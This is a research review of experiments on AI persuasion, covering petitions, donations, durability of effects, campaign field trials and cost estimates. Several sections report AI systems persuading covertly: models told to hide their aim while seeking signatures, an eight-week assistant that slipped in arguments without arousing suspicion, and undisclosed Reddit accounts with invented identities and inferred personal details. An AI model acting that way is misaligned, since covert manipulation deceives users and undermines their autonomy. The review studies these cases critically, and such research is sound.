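Kobi Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt and colleagues measured actions directly in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in September 2025 and March 2026. Participants spent about seven minutes talking to a leading AI model about one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. The researchers instructed the model to get participants to sign without revealing that aim.

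The researchers then asked participants whether they wanted to sign. They counted those who said yes only if they opened a petition page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and clicked to sign. The details went to the petition's website and the researchers did not store them, so the results don't show whether the names were genuine.

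The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. The second experiment used strategies designed to produce action, but these probably explain only part of the larger effect. Both experiments also included instructions to give facts about the issue, which raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16.2 in the second. The participants, petitions and models also differed between the two experiments.

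The conversations also affected donations. In the first experiment, participants gave the petition's organisation an extra 8p on average out of a bonus of between 50p and £4. When they could switch other money they had raised to a different charity, they were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with that organisation. In the second experiment, the share who directed a 25p donation to the organisation rose by 6.1 points. The effect was weaker on a repetitive clicking task that raised money for the cause. People in the persuasion group made 2.3 more clicks out of a possible 100, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

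These effects are as large as those in many experiments with face-to-face canvassing or direct messages, according to the paper's review of other petition research. But the researchers paid participants for their time and gave them the chance to sign straight after the conversation. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also point out that signing a petition takes little effort, and that the results may not extend to harder decisions such as whether to get vaccinated.

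### Why opinions and signatures came apart

The chatbots that changed the most minds did not reliably collect the most signatures. In the first experiment, which combined five models with three kinds of instructions, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across the 15 conditions. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight strategies. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

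That is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because each correlation has so few data points. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.47 to 0.55 for the 15 conditions and −0.60 to 0.79 for the eight. Each of the 15 conditions also had only about 430 people, so chance could easily move a condition's signing effect by several points, and noise of that kind pulls a correlation towards zero. Because the results compare chatbots rather than people, they also don't show that an individual who changes their mind is no more likely to sign.

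The comparison between instructions is more convincing, because it uses larger groups. In the first experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for a varied set of other instructions. The effects on signing were almost the same, at about 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, the fact-based strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures:

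| Strategy | Increase in signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the strategies below | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Lead the person through increasingly specific commitments | 20.6 |
| Give facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |

The other four strategies fell between these extremes. All eight produced many signatures, though some had no significant effect on opinion. Across conditions, the amount participants said they had learned had a correlation of about 0.86 with the effect on support and about −0.15 with the effect on signing.

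The likely explanation is that the two outcomes depend on different people. Most of the change in opinion came from participants who did not already support the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from those who did. Facts can persuade unconvinced people, but people who already agree mainly need a reason to act now. The researchers checked whether supporters' opinions had not moved only because they were already near the top of the scale, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern.

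Vargiu and Nai describe a similar asymmetry in Lin and colleagues' election experiments, where chatbots were better at persuading people who opposed a candidate than at mobilising supporters. Those experiments relied on what people said they would do, so they may have understated mobilisation. A chatbot can win votes for a campaign by changing which candidate someone prefers or by getting an existing supporter to vote, and an opinion scale measures only the change in preference.

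For this reason, the advantage of fact-filled conversations in experiments on opinion may not carry over to action. Ranking models by how far they move opinions could also be a poor guide to which would raise the most money.

### Donations against professional fundraisers

The contest between AI and expert human persuaders ended with a test of whether persuasion leads people to act. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers competed in text chat against Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

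People who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more than people who had a neutral chat (95% confidence interval 16.6p to 26.0p), and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more (1.5p to 11.6p). The 14.7p difference between the AI and the canvassers is fairly precise (11.3p to 18.1p). The claim that the AI was more than three times as effective is less precise, because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from very small to about half the AI's.

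Much of the AI's lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and its donors gave about 13p more on average.

The AI's effect on donations was also more than four times the effect in the first petition experiment, which was 4.9% of the bonus. The chatbots in that experiment were trying to get a signature, and most of the information they were told to give was not about the value of a donation. The charity, model and participants differed too, but a conversation that asks for money should raise more money than one that asks for something else.

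The stakes were very low, since participants were giving away part of a bonus they had just received. Someone deciding whether to set up a monthly payment from their own bank account might respond differently.

### What remains after a month, and after ten

Several teams have gone back to participants to see whether the effects lasted. The table puts their results side by side.

| What the AI conversation changed | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Persistence |
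|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on British policy (GPT-4o) | 1 month | – | – | 36% to 42% |
| Preference between US candidates | about 1 month | – | – | about one third |
| Three-item immigration index, five-point scale | 5 weeks | 0.363 | 0.206 | 57% |
| Opinions on British policy (2025 and 2026 models) | median 10 months | 12.9 scale points | 1.9 scale points | 14% |
| Donations from a £1 bonus | about 4.5 months | 21.3p | not detectable | – |

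The one-month figures for British policy come from the 19-model study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Vargiu and Nai report the figure for candidates, which comes from Lin and colleagues. The immigration index is from Chen and colleagues.

The longest follow-up, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues carried out in September 2026, was not planned in advance. In it, 2,782 people from the opinion experiments answered the same questions again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI still had an effect of 1.9 points (interval 0.4 to 3.3), while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The AI's lead over the human persuaders had shrunk from more than 5 points to 1.5.

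The AI retained 14% of its initial effect and the humans 5%, but this difference isn't enough to conclude that AI persuasion lasts longer. The intervals for the later effects are wide enough that either group could have retained up to about a quarter of its initial effect.

These results suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then much more slowly. If it lost the same share each month and 14% remained after ten months, about 82% would have remained after one month, but far less remained at the one-month follow-ups. Conversely, if 40% remained after one month and the effect kept shrinking at that rate, almost nothing would remain after ten. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues. Research on older media has found a similar pattern. Baum and colleagues cite a study of newspaper opinion pieces whose effect fell by about half in ten days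 and then stayed at that level for up to a month.

In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and decided again how much to give. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect, and the difference between them was 1.4p (interval −2.2p to 5.0p). But the charity still had the money from the first round. A donation, signature or vote counts even if the person's enthusiasm is gone a week later, so fading effects matter much less to a campaign that talks to people just before they act than to one that hopes to change opinion permanently.

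### Persistence depends on what researchers ask

The 57% persistence on Chen and colleagues' immigration index is the highest of the figures for political opinion, but on the tuition question alone it was nearer 40%, based on rounded gains in supporters of about 13 percentage points at first and 5 later. The detailed results in the paper's appendix put those gains at 15.5 and 6.9 points, a persistence of 45%. The same calculation gives 37% and 45% for the index's other two questions.

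Counting supporters can make an effect look shorter-lived than it is. Suppose one person moves from 3 to 4 on the five-point scale, becoming a supporter, and later slips back to 3. Another moves from 1 to 3 and later slips back to 2. The number of supporters rises by one and then returns to where it started, while the average is still up by a third of its original increase.

Chance could also explain the gap. Given the published standard errors, persistence could be anywhere from roughly 37% to 76% for the index and from 23% to 66% for the tuition question. About a third of participants also did not return after five weeks. The immediate effect includes these people and the later effect does not, so the persistence estimates would be wrong if they had responded differently from those who came back. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating both effects from the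 same conversations.

Some effects seem not to fade over two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether a conversation with an AI could make 400 people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was 0.187 points both immediately and after 14 days, though the uncertainty interval for the change between those times includes a loss of about half the effect.

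*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used an index to measure how far people had moved in the chatbot's direction. The index rose from 0.087 just after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later, but much of that rise was not due to persuasion, because the index also rose for neutral conversations. The difference between persuasive and neutral conversations went from 0.107 to 0.128 in a sample of about 50 people. The effect evidently lasted, but there is little reason to think it grew.

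Changes in political opinion may fade faster than changes in intellectual humility because people keep hearing opposing political views but rarely come across arguments against intellectual humility in the news. Baum and colleagues suggest that attitudes are likely to be short-lived where people encounter conflicting information in everyday life.

### Repeated conversations

People who use an assistant every day could hear its arguments many times, and whether the effects add up matters more than how fast any one of them fades. In the simplest model, every conversation has the same immediate effect *d*, and a fraction *p* of the total remains by the time of the next one. After many conversations, the effect approaches

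*d* × (1 + *p* + *p*² + …) = *d* / (1 − *p*)

If each conversation moves someone 10 scale points and 40% of that shift remains after a month, monthly conversations eventually keep the person about 17 points from where they would have been. With weekly conversations and the same rate of decay, about 81% of the shift remains at the next conversation, and the total is about 52 points.

The 52-point figure is hard to believe because it requires the fifth conversation to be as persuasive as the first, although the person has already heard the best arguments and may be close to the end of the scale. At the other extreme, each new conversation might only remind people of what they had forgotten, restoring the effect to 10 points but never raising it further. An experiment with one conversation is equally consistent with either figure.

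Experiments on partisan news have not settled how much a second exposure adds. Baum and colleagues had people read a Fox News or MSNBC article about legalising marijuana, and some read a second one a week later. They found no reliable sign that two articles had more effect than one, but the estimates were so imprecise that, for Fox News, the effect of two articles could have been anything from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one. They calculated that a proper test would need between about 11,000 and 33,000 people, depending on the design, even if the second article worked as well as the first.

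Chatbots should be easier to test because their effects are larger, and the required sample shrinks with the square of the effect. One Fox News article moved opinion by 0.139 standard deviations. If a chatbot moves it by 0.36, the required sample falls from the 11,000 people to about 1,600, or to about 6,600 if the second conversation adds only half as much as the first. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues name repeated conversations as a question for future research.

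*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is the closest thing to such a test so far. The researchers built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before any persuasion began. For the next eight weeks, some had an ordinary chatbot, while others had one that argued against their views on universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion, such as when a user asked about the economy.

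The covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or just under 1 scale point if the standard deviation is 25. At the end of the study, some people who had used the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 9 points. The researchers conclude that chatbots are very persuasive in such conversations, but that these rarely happen naturally. The covert campaign's average effect is what one would expect if about one user in ten had had a conversation like the open one just before the final survey.

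This is good evidence that an assistant can't easily shift opinion by slipping in arguments when the chance arises. It is weaker evidence on whether effects accumulate, because most users seem to have had few persuasive exchanges. The comparison also favours the open conversation, because its effect had no time to fade. Someone who chose to discuss politics with a chatbot every week would be in a very different position from these users.

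There is very little direct evidence about people like that. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) report in *When LLMs Manipulate* that people recovered 28% more slowly after three or more manipulative exchanges. But the study had only 120 participants and lasted a week, and the recovery rate comes from the researchers' own mathematical model of how influence spreads and fades.

Months of use could also change how people respond to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust and feel attached to them. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, describe people who resist. In transcripts from an experiment where a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, they found participants who dismissed it as naive or grew angry with it. One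 wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." In a study with a single conversation, that person counts as someone whose opinion did not change. Over several months, they might stop using the chatbot or come to distrust every chatbot that brings up politics.

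## Field trials in real campaigns and forums

Outside a survey, people can throw away a leaflet, scroll past an advertisement or stop replying to a chatbot. A field trial includes people who do this, because it compares everyone the campaign targeted with everyone it left alone.

Suppose canvassers talk with 25% of the voters they target, and support for their candidate ends up 0.5 percentage points higher in the whole targeted group than in the control group. If the visits had no effect on people who didn't answer the door, the conversations raised support among those who had them by an average of 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 points. The campaign gains an average of 0.5 points per targeted voter, but the 2-point effect is the one to compare with a survey experiment.

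Opponents keep campaigning during a field trial, and their messages reach both the treatment and control groups. The trial therefore measures what one side's message adds when voters are also hearing from the other side.

Researchers also measure the outcome separately from the message. They check official records of who voted, or survey people days or weeks later without mentioning the campaign, so respondents have little reason to give a polite answer. Because ballots are secret, researchers still need surveys to learn how individuals voted. Some trials avoid relying on surveys by randomly assigning whole precincts and comparing the official vote counts.

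### Forty-nine trials of campaign contact

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier American studies of mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect on which candidate people choose in a general election is zero. The averages from the earlier studies depend heavily on the type of election and on timing:

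| Type of contact | Average effect on vote, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| General election, in the last two months | 0.13 (−0.29 to 0.55) |
| General election, earlier, measured immediately | 2.13 (−0.20 to 4.45) |
| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.59 (−2.52 to 1.35) |
| Primary election | 4.51 (−1.40 to 10.42) |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 (1.44 to 5.03) |

Kalla and Broockman think the result for the last two months arises because, by the last weeks of a campaign, voters have already heard the arguments they care about, and most of them can decide how to vote from party labels. The result can't be due to people ignoring the message, because Kalla and Broockman used the effect per person contacted wherever they could. Opponents' replies can't have cancelled out the effect either, because they reached the control group too.

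Campaign contact seems to work better in primaries and ballot measures, where people have no party labels to guide them. The evidence is stronger for ballot measures, because the interval for primaries includes zero. Similarly, Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved opinion much more on a Massachusetts psychedelics measure than on Harris and Trump.

Early contact often works at first, but its effect then fades. In one study, television advertisements raised a candidate's support by 5.4 points when researchers measured it immediately, but the later estimate was −0.2. In a study of mail, the estimate fell from 3.0 to −0.7. Both campaigns would have looked successful if researchers had stopped at the first survey.

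The average for the last two months is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Judging by the published intervals, one mail experiment accounts for about 72% of the statistical weight. Without it, the average would be about 0.4 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. That interval includes an effect of 1 point per person contacted, which would be valuable in a close race.

Kalla and Broockman's own nine studies add most to the evidence on face-to-face contact, which had been very imprecise. Working America, which canvasses door to door, ran the campaigns in 2015 and 2016. The studies increased the statistical evidence on personal contact more than tenfold, and their average effect was also zero. No other canvasser had visited most of the voters, so repeated canvassing doesn't explain the lack of an average effect.

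Only two of the earlier trials near a general election found statistically significant effects. In one, the candidate did the canvassing. In the other, the campaign surveyed voters to find persuadable ones, then sent them mail, which moved votes by 3.9 points. Most voters don't answer such surveys, so a campaign can't use this method on many people. Kalla and Broockman think persuasion of this kind also requires an opponent with unusually unpopular positions.

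Working America identified persuadable voters another way, by running experiments early in the campaign and concentrating on the groups that responded. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition, according to Kalla and Broockman's *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (2017). Software could run many more such experiments than canvassers, though the campaign would still need to find out whom the software had persuaded.

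### Trials of whole advertising campaigns

A common objection to field trials is that they expose people to too little persuasion to show its effect. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a whole campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertising against Donald Trump in five closely fought states. It aimed at voters who followed politics little and whom a statistical model rated as neither firmly for nor firmly against Trump. Acronym targeted about 1.7 million people and withheld the ads from a random control group of about 290,000. The average targeted person received 754 ad impressions.

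Official records showed almost no difference in turnout. The estimate was −0.06 percentage points (95% interval −0.30 to 0.17), and an equivalence test ruled out an effect larger than a third of a point in either direction.

That average may hide opposite effects. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people leaning towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. The 0.7-point difference was only just significant (P = 0.036). Another reason for caution is that Aggarwal and colleagues had planned to compare people by party registration, but it was missing for 72% of them, so they turned to the model's scores. Taken at face value, the estimates amount to roughly 1,800 extra votes from Biden leaners and 1,300 fewer from Trump leaners across all five states.

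The team had no data on how people voted, so the campaign could have changed some minds without changing turnout. The trial also cannot show whether Trump leaners stayed home because they thought less of him or because they had lost enthusiasm. But given the small effects on turnout, Aggarwal and colleagues consider it implausible that the $150,000 Russia spent on Facebook ads in its 2016 campaign could have changed turnout enough to affect the election result.

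In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues reversed the usual design by taking ads away. Working with Meta, which could not block publication, they removed all political ads from randomly chosen users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The experiments involved 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users who kept their ads saw an average of 23 political ones a week. Because both parties' ads were removed, the overall comparison measures only the effect that remains after the two sides' ads partly cancel each other out.

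Allcott and colleagues detected no effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation or views of the candidates. They could rule out an effect on favourability towards Trump larger than 0.024 standard deviations, which is about 0.6 scale points if the standard deviation is 25.

The result on votes is less conclusive. People mostly saw their own party's ads, so the researchers could estimate how those ads affected votes for that party's candidate. They estimated a gain of 2.0 net votes per 100 people who saw the ads, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. A gain that large would be very valuable to a campaign, but it is hard to reconcile with the fact that views of Trump barely changed. The trial also provides little evidence of how well ads can change minds, because that was not their main purpose. On Facebook, 46% of the presidential ads that users saw were for fundraising, and only 26% were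 for persuasion.

### Campaigns' own tests of their advertisements

Campaigns test many ads in survey experiments before paying to show them. Outsiders usually hear about these tests only when someone chooses to publish them, and people are more likely to publish a success than a failure. Because of this publication bias, the published tests make ads look more effective than the full set of tests would.

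A made-up case shows how large the bias can be. Suppose every ad raises a candidate's support by 0.5 percentage points, and each test has a standard error of 1 point. Out of 100 tests, about seven will find a statistically significant gain. If only those seven are published, readers will see an average effect of 2.4 points, nearly five times the true one. A complete archive avoids this bias because it also includes the other 93 tests.

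*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses an archive from Swayable, a company that tests ads for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns. The archive holds all 146 experiments that 51 campaigns ran on the platform in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. The campaigns could not leave out tests that had gone badly. The archive still doesn't represent all political advertising, because it has no Republican ads and includes only ads that campaigns thought were worth testing.

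| Elections | Average effect of an ad on vote choice, in percentage points | Standard deviation of the ads' true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Other offices, 2018 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Other offices, 2020 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| President, 2020 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Swayable measured these effects immediately after people watched the ads, and Hewitt and colleagues expect them to be much smaller in the field. The ad effects are still a useful baseline for AI, because Lin and colleagues also asked people about their presidential vote immediately after they talked to a chatbot. Harris's share of the vote was 3.1 points higher among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who talked to the pro-Trump one. If the two chatbots had equal and opposite effects, each shifted her share by about 1.5 points, roughly twice the effect of an average presidential ad in 2020. The comparison is rough because the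 elections and candidates differed.

The archive's results can be reconciled with those of an earlier series of tests. In 2016 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 presidential ads on about 34,000 people in 59 experiments. They concluded in 2020 that the effects were small whatever the message, sender or audience. Hewitt and colleagues stress how much ads differ. Both descriptions can be right, because a standard deviation of 0.3 points is small in absolute terms but more than a third of the 0.8-point average.

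Those differences matter to a campaign showing an ad to a very large number of people. A presidential ad one standard deviation better than average has an effect of 1.1 points, and one a standard deviation worse has an effect of 0.5 points. If a tenth of each effect lasts until election day, showing the better ad to a million voters wins about 1,100 votes, while showing them the worse one wins about 500 for the same advertising bill.

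Campaigns can't easily pick the better ad by judgement. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code each ad for features such as tone, emotion, messenger and use of facts, and found that these explained very little of the variation in how persuasive the ads were. Features that predicted success in 2018 often failed to do so in 2020. The team concluded from simulations that a campaign should spend over 10% of its media budget on experiments. Language models make it easy to write many versions of a message, so testing could become more valuable, provided the versions differ in how well they persuade.

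### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

The University of Zurich experiment tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in a study. It ran on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team used accounts made to look like ordinary users' to reply to 1,061 posts.

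*Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's summary of the results, describes three randomly assigned kinds of reply. One used only the text of the post. Another also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third came from a model trained on comments that had already changed minds on the forum. For each post the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the chosen reply before it went up.

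The team counted a comment as successful if it earned a delta, the symbol that posters award to a comment that has changed their view. Generic AI replies earned a delta 17% of the time, personalised ones 18%, and those in the forum's own style 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. The team concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

The comparison with people is much weaker than the comparison between kinds of AI reply, because the team randomly assigned posts to a kind of AI reply but not to human commenters. The 3% is an average over everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote a single hasty sentence. When the team looked at individual users with at least 30 comments, the personalised AI still did better than about 99% of them. That addresses the problem of careless commenters, but not the differences in which posts people and AI answered.

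The figures also leave out 583 of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. If posters were more likely to delete a post when the discussion hadn't changed their minds, the success rates are too high. The remaining posts produced about 70 deltas, so even if none of the deleted posts had produced one, the AI's overall rate would be about 6.6%. That is more than twice the human rate, though allowing for deletions might lower the human rate as well.

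A delta can also stand for a small change of view. In one discussion the team used as an illustration, the poster argued that teachers in hard-to-fill subjects should earn more. The poster gave one delta to a commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored, and another for the argument that all teachers should be paid well. Neither delta shows how far the poster would have moved on a 0 to 100 scale, or whether the change lasted until the next day. People who post on this forum have also asked strangers to persuade them, which few voters do.

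The comparison between kinds of AI reply did use random assignment, and its result fits the survey evidence on targeting. Personal information added about one percentage point, which is far too little to distinguish from chance with roughly 160 posts in each group.

The experiment caused an outcry when the forum's moderators revealed it in April 2025. The team had experimented on people without their consent and inferred personal details about them, on a forum that banned undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts had invented identities, including that of a rape victim. Reddit also condemned the study, and the researchers decided not to publish it formally. The summary therefore remains the main account of the results, but it lacks the detail needed to check them properly. According to the summary, no user voiced a suspicion that AI wrote the comments.

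### Chatbots that help people vote

Other researchers have given voters chatbots that inform rather than persuade. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 California voters before the November 2024 election and assigned each a ballot measure on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Half could consult a chatbot that drew its answers from the state's official voter guide, and the control group had the guide itself. Participants were paid and knew they were in a study, so this was a survey experiment held during a real election rather than a field trial.

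The chatbot helped people find answers to questions that required reading further into the guide, raising the share of correct answers from 76% to 89%, but it made no difference on basic questions. A week later, when participants answered similar questions without either source, the two groups did equally well.

After the election, Ash and colleagues asked people whether and how they had voted. Turnout on the assigned measure was 0.7 percentage points lower in the chatbot group, with an interval from about −5.2 to 3.8. That rules out a large effect, but not a smaller one that a campaign would still care about. The results on the direction of the vote are much less informative, because only 218 to 262 people answered for each measure. The chatbot group was 9 points more likely to have voted for tougher penalties, with an interval from about −3 to 21. A neutral chatbot had no obvious reason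 to shift votes toward either side, but this experiment could easily have missed such a shift.

Semra Sevi and colleagues also found that people can learn about politics without changing their preferences much. Macdonald (2026) reports that they had nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 with no party affiliation talk to a neutral chatbot about the issues they cared about. Participants' knowledge of where the parties stood on those issues improved by about 13 percentage points, but the conversations had little effect on their party preference or voting intention.

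These results are consistent with the finding that fact-filled chatbots persuade, because those chatbots present facts that favour one side. A neutral chatbot gives people reasons to move in both directions, so some users may have moved towards a measure and others away from it, leaving the average unchanged.

### A persuasive assistant in daily use

The eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive assistant comes closest to a field trial of a persuasive chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports that the chatbot raised universal basic income in only about 3.4% of the treatment group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added the same economic news story and suggested topics to the platform for all participants, and by the end 60% of the treatment group had encountered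 it.

Low exposure explains only part of the small effect. Being in the persuasion group raised the share of users who heard the chatbot's assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Adjusting for this exposure rate, the researchers estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the users the argument reached. That is twice the average effect across all users, but less than a fifth of the 0.36 standard deviations that one openly persuasive conversation produced.

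The covert arguments were also brief. In a typical conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the subject received more than twice as many persuasive arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

Dividing 0.034 by 0.36 gives a discount factor of about 0.09, which is the fraction of a survey experiment's effect that remains in ordinary life. This factor applies to a company that slips political arguments into an everyday assistant. A campaign whose chatbot argues openly would probably keep more of the effect on each person who talked to it, but it would first have to find people willing to talk to it.

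Even though the persuasion was restrained, users in the persuasion group were more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it any less during the study, but the researchers were paying everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week. The volunteers were also unusual, since only 4,423 of the 4.97 million registered voters invited enrolled.

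### No trial yet of AI conversations and votes

The assistant experiment measured attitudes. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published field trial that randomly assigned voters to AI texts, calls or chatbots and then measured how they voted. But CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that more campaigns are using AI texts.

The closest studies measure beliefs and trust instead. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) measured the beliefs of more than 5,000 registered voters around the 2024 election, comparing chatbot conversations with static articles as a defence against false claims about elections. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a trial of AI conversations on WhatsApp during Brazil's October 2026 elections. The trial was designed to measure trust and belief in conspiracy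 theories.

A trial could measure turnout, since American states record who voted, but it would have to be very large. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* describes a trial in which ordinary text messages raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points. A simple comparison needs more than 600,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

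A chatbot's effect could be even harder to detect, because most people don't reply. A vendor quoted in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* said that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At the top of both ranges, 2% of recipients have a long conversation. If each of those conversations raised the chance of voting by 5 percentage points, the average effect across all recipients would be 0.1 points, and a trial would need almost four million people per group to detect it.

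Researchers could text fewer people by waiting for replies before randomly assigning those who answer to a political conversation or a neutral one. The same effect would then average 1 point among those who replied. About 39,000 repliers per group would be enough to detect it, so researchers would need to text fewer than 800,000 people in total instead of nearly eight million. The result would apply only to people who answer political texts, but the campaign would already know how many people do.

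## Calculations that include the cost of reaching people

A campaign pays for its texts and advertisements whether or not anyone responds, so even a very persuasive chatbot can be an expensive way to win support. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a video advertisement. The sum behind both figures is short:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per exposure / (effect in the survey experiment × discount factor)

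A "persuaded voter" here means one more person who supports a policy (lower college tuition for undocumented immigrants), which is easier to achieve than one more vote for a candidate.

### The published estimate

The chatbot and the video were about equally persuasive in the survey experiment, so Chen and colleagues assumed the same lasting effect for both, a gain of 5 percentage points in support after about a month. Using the appendix's more exact figure of 6.9 points would cut every estimate by about a quarter without changing the ranking.

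For the video, Chen and colleagues priced YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip. Political practitioners told them that these had recently cost about $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents each. They then assumed that only 1% of the 5-point effect would survive outside a survey. That leaves 0.05 percentage points, or one new supporter for every 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

A conversation costs much more than a view, because someone has to agree to it. Chen and colleagues priced three ways of finding people:

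| Recruitment | Spending | Conversations | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ads, no payment | $199.74 on ads | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ads offering $1 | $96.35 on ads, $168 on gift cards | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific survey panel | payments and fees | – | $2.39 | $48 |

Each cost per conversation includes about 5 cents for running the model. Chen and colleagues did not discount the chatbot's effect, so they expected 100 conversations to produce five new supporters.

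The Meta figures come from very few conversations. The count of 55 could easily have been anywhere from 41 to 72 by chance, which would put the cost per voter between about $57 and $97. The definition of a conversation was also generous, since a Meta user had to send only one message, while the typical participant in the survey experiment sent four. Of the 248 people who responded to the $1 offer, 59% said nothing to the chatbot, and at least 66 of them still claimed the payment. If only the 73 conversations with two or more messages count, the cost per voter for the $1 offer rises from $53 to $73.

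The paper has since appeared in a journal with almost the same result. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives the journal version's range as $48 to $75 for chatbots, compared with still $100 for traditional methods.

### Where the 1% came from

Participants in the survey experiment had to watch the video and were told to pay careful attention. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues contacted 17 academics and campaign practitioners who knew how such experiments compare with real campaigns, and 12 replied. The researchers described a video that had raised support for an immigration policy by 16 percentage points and asked what share of that effect would remain if people saw it as a YouTube ad.

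The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest. They pointed to the tiny effects in most field trials and to research showing that experts overestimate how well they can predict persuasion. They call this choice conservative, and it is conservative about advertisements, but it favours the chatbot when the two are compared.

The question was also about the effect one day after viewing, but Chen and colleagues applied the answer to an effect measured after five weeks. The experts had presumably allowed for a day of fading, so the estimate for the video counts that day twice. This could matter because persuasion seems to fade fastest at the start.

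### The same sum with other discounts

The first row below is the published estimate. The other rows use the same formula but do not appear in the paper.

| Assumption | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ads keep 1% of the effect, chatbots 100% | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| Both keep 1% | $100 | $4,780 to $7,360 |
| Both keep 14% | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| Both keep 60% | $1.70 | $80 to $123 |
| Ads keep 14%, chatbots 100% | $7 | $48 to $74 |

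When both methods have the same discount factor, it cancels out, leaving only the price of an exposure to compare. One method costs 5 cents per exposure and the other costs $2.39 to $3.68, which is 48 to 74 times as much. The published ranking therefore depends entirely on the unequal discounts.

The discounts also have to be very unequal for any chatbot route to be cheaper than the advertisement. Even if chatbots keep their full effect, the advertisement is cheaper than every chatbot route once it keeps more than about 2.1% of its own effect. The ranking might still have been wrong even if 11 of the 12 experts were right about advertisements.

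The price of advertising matters as much as the discount. According to Google's data, these ads cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, far below the practitioners' $50. At Google's prices, an ad that keeps just 1% of its effect would still cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter, again less than any of the chatbot routes.

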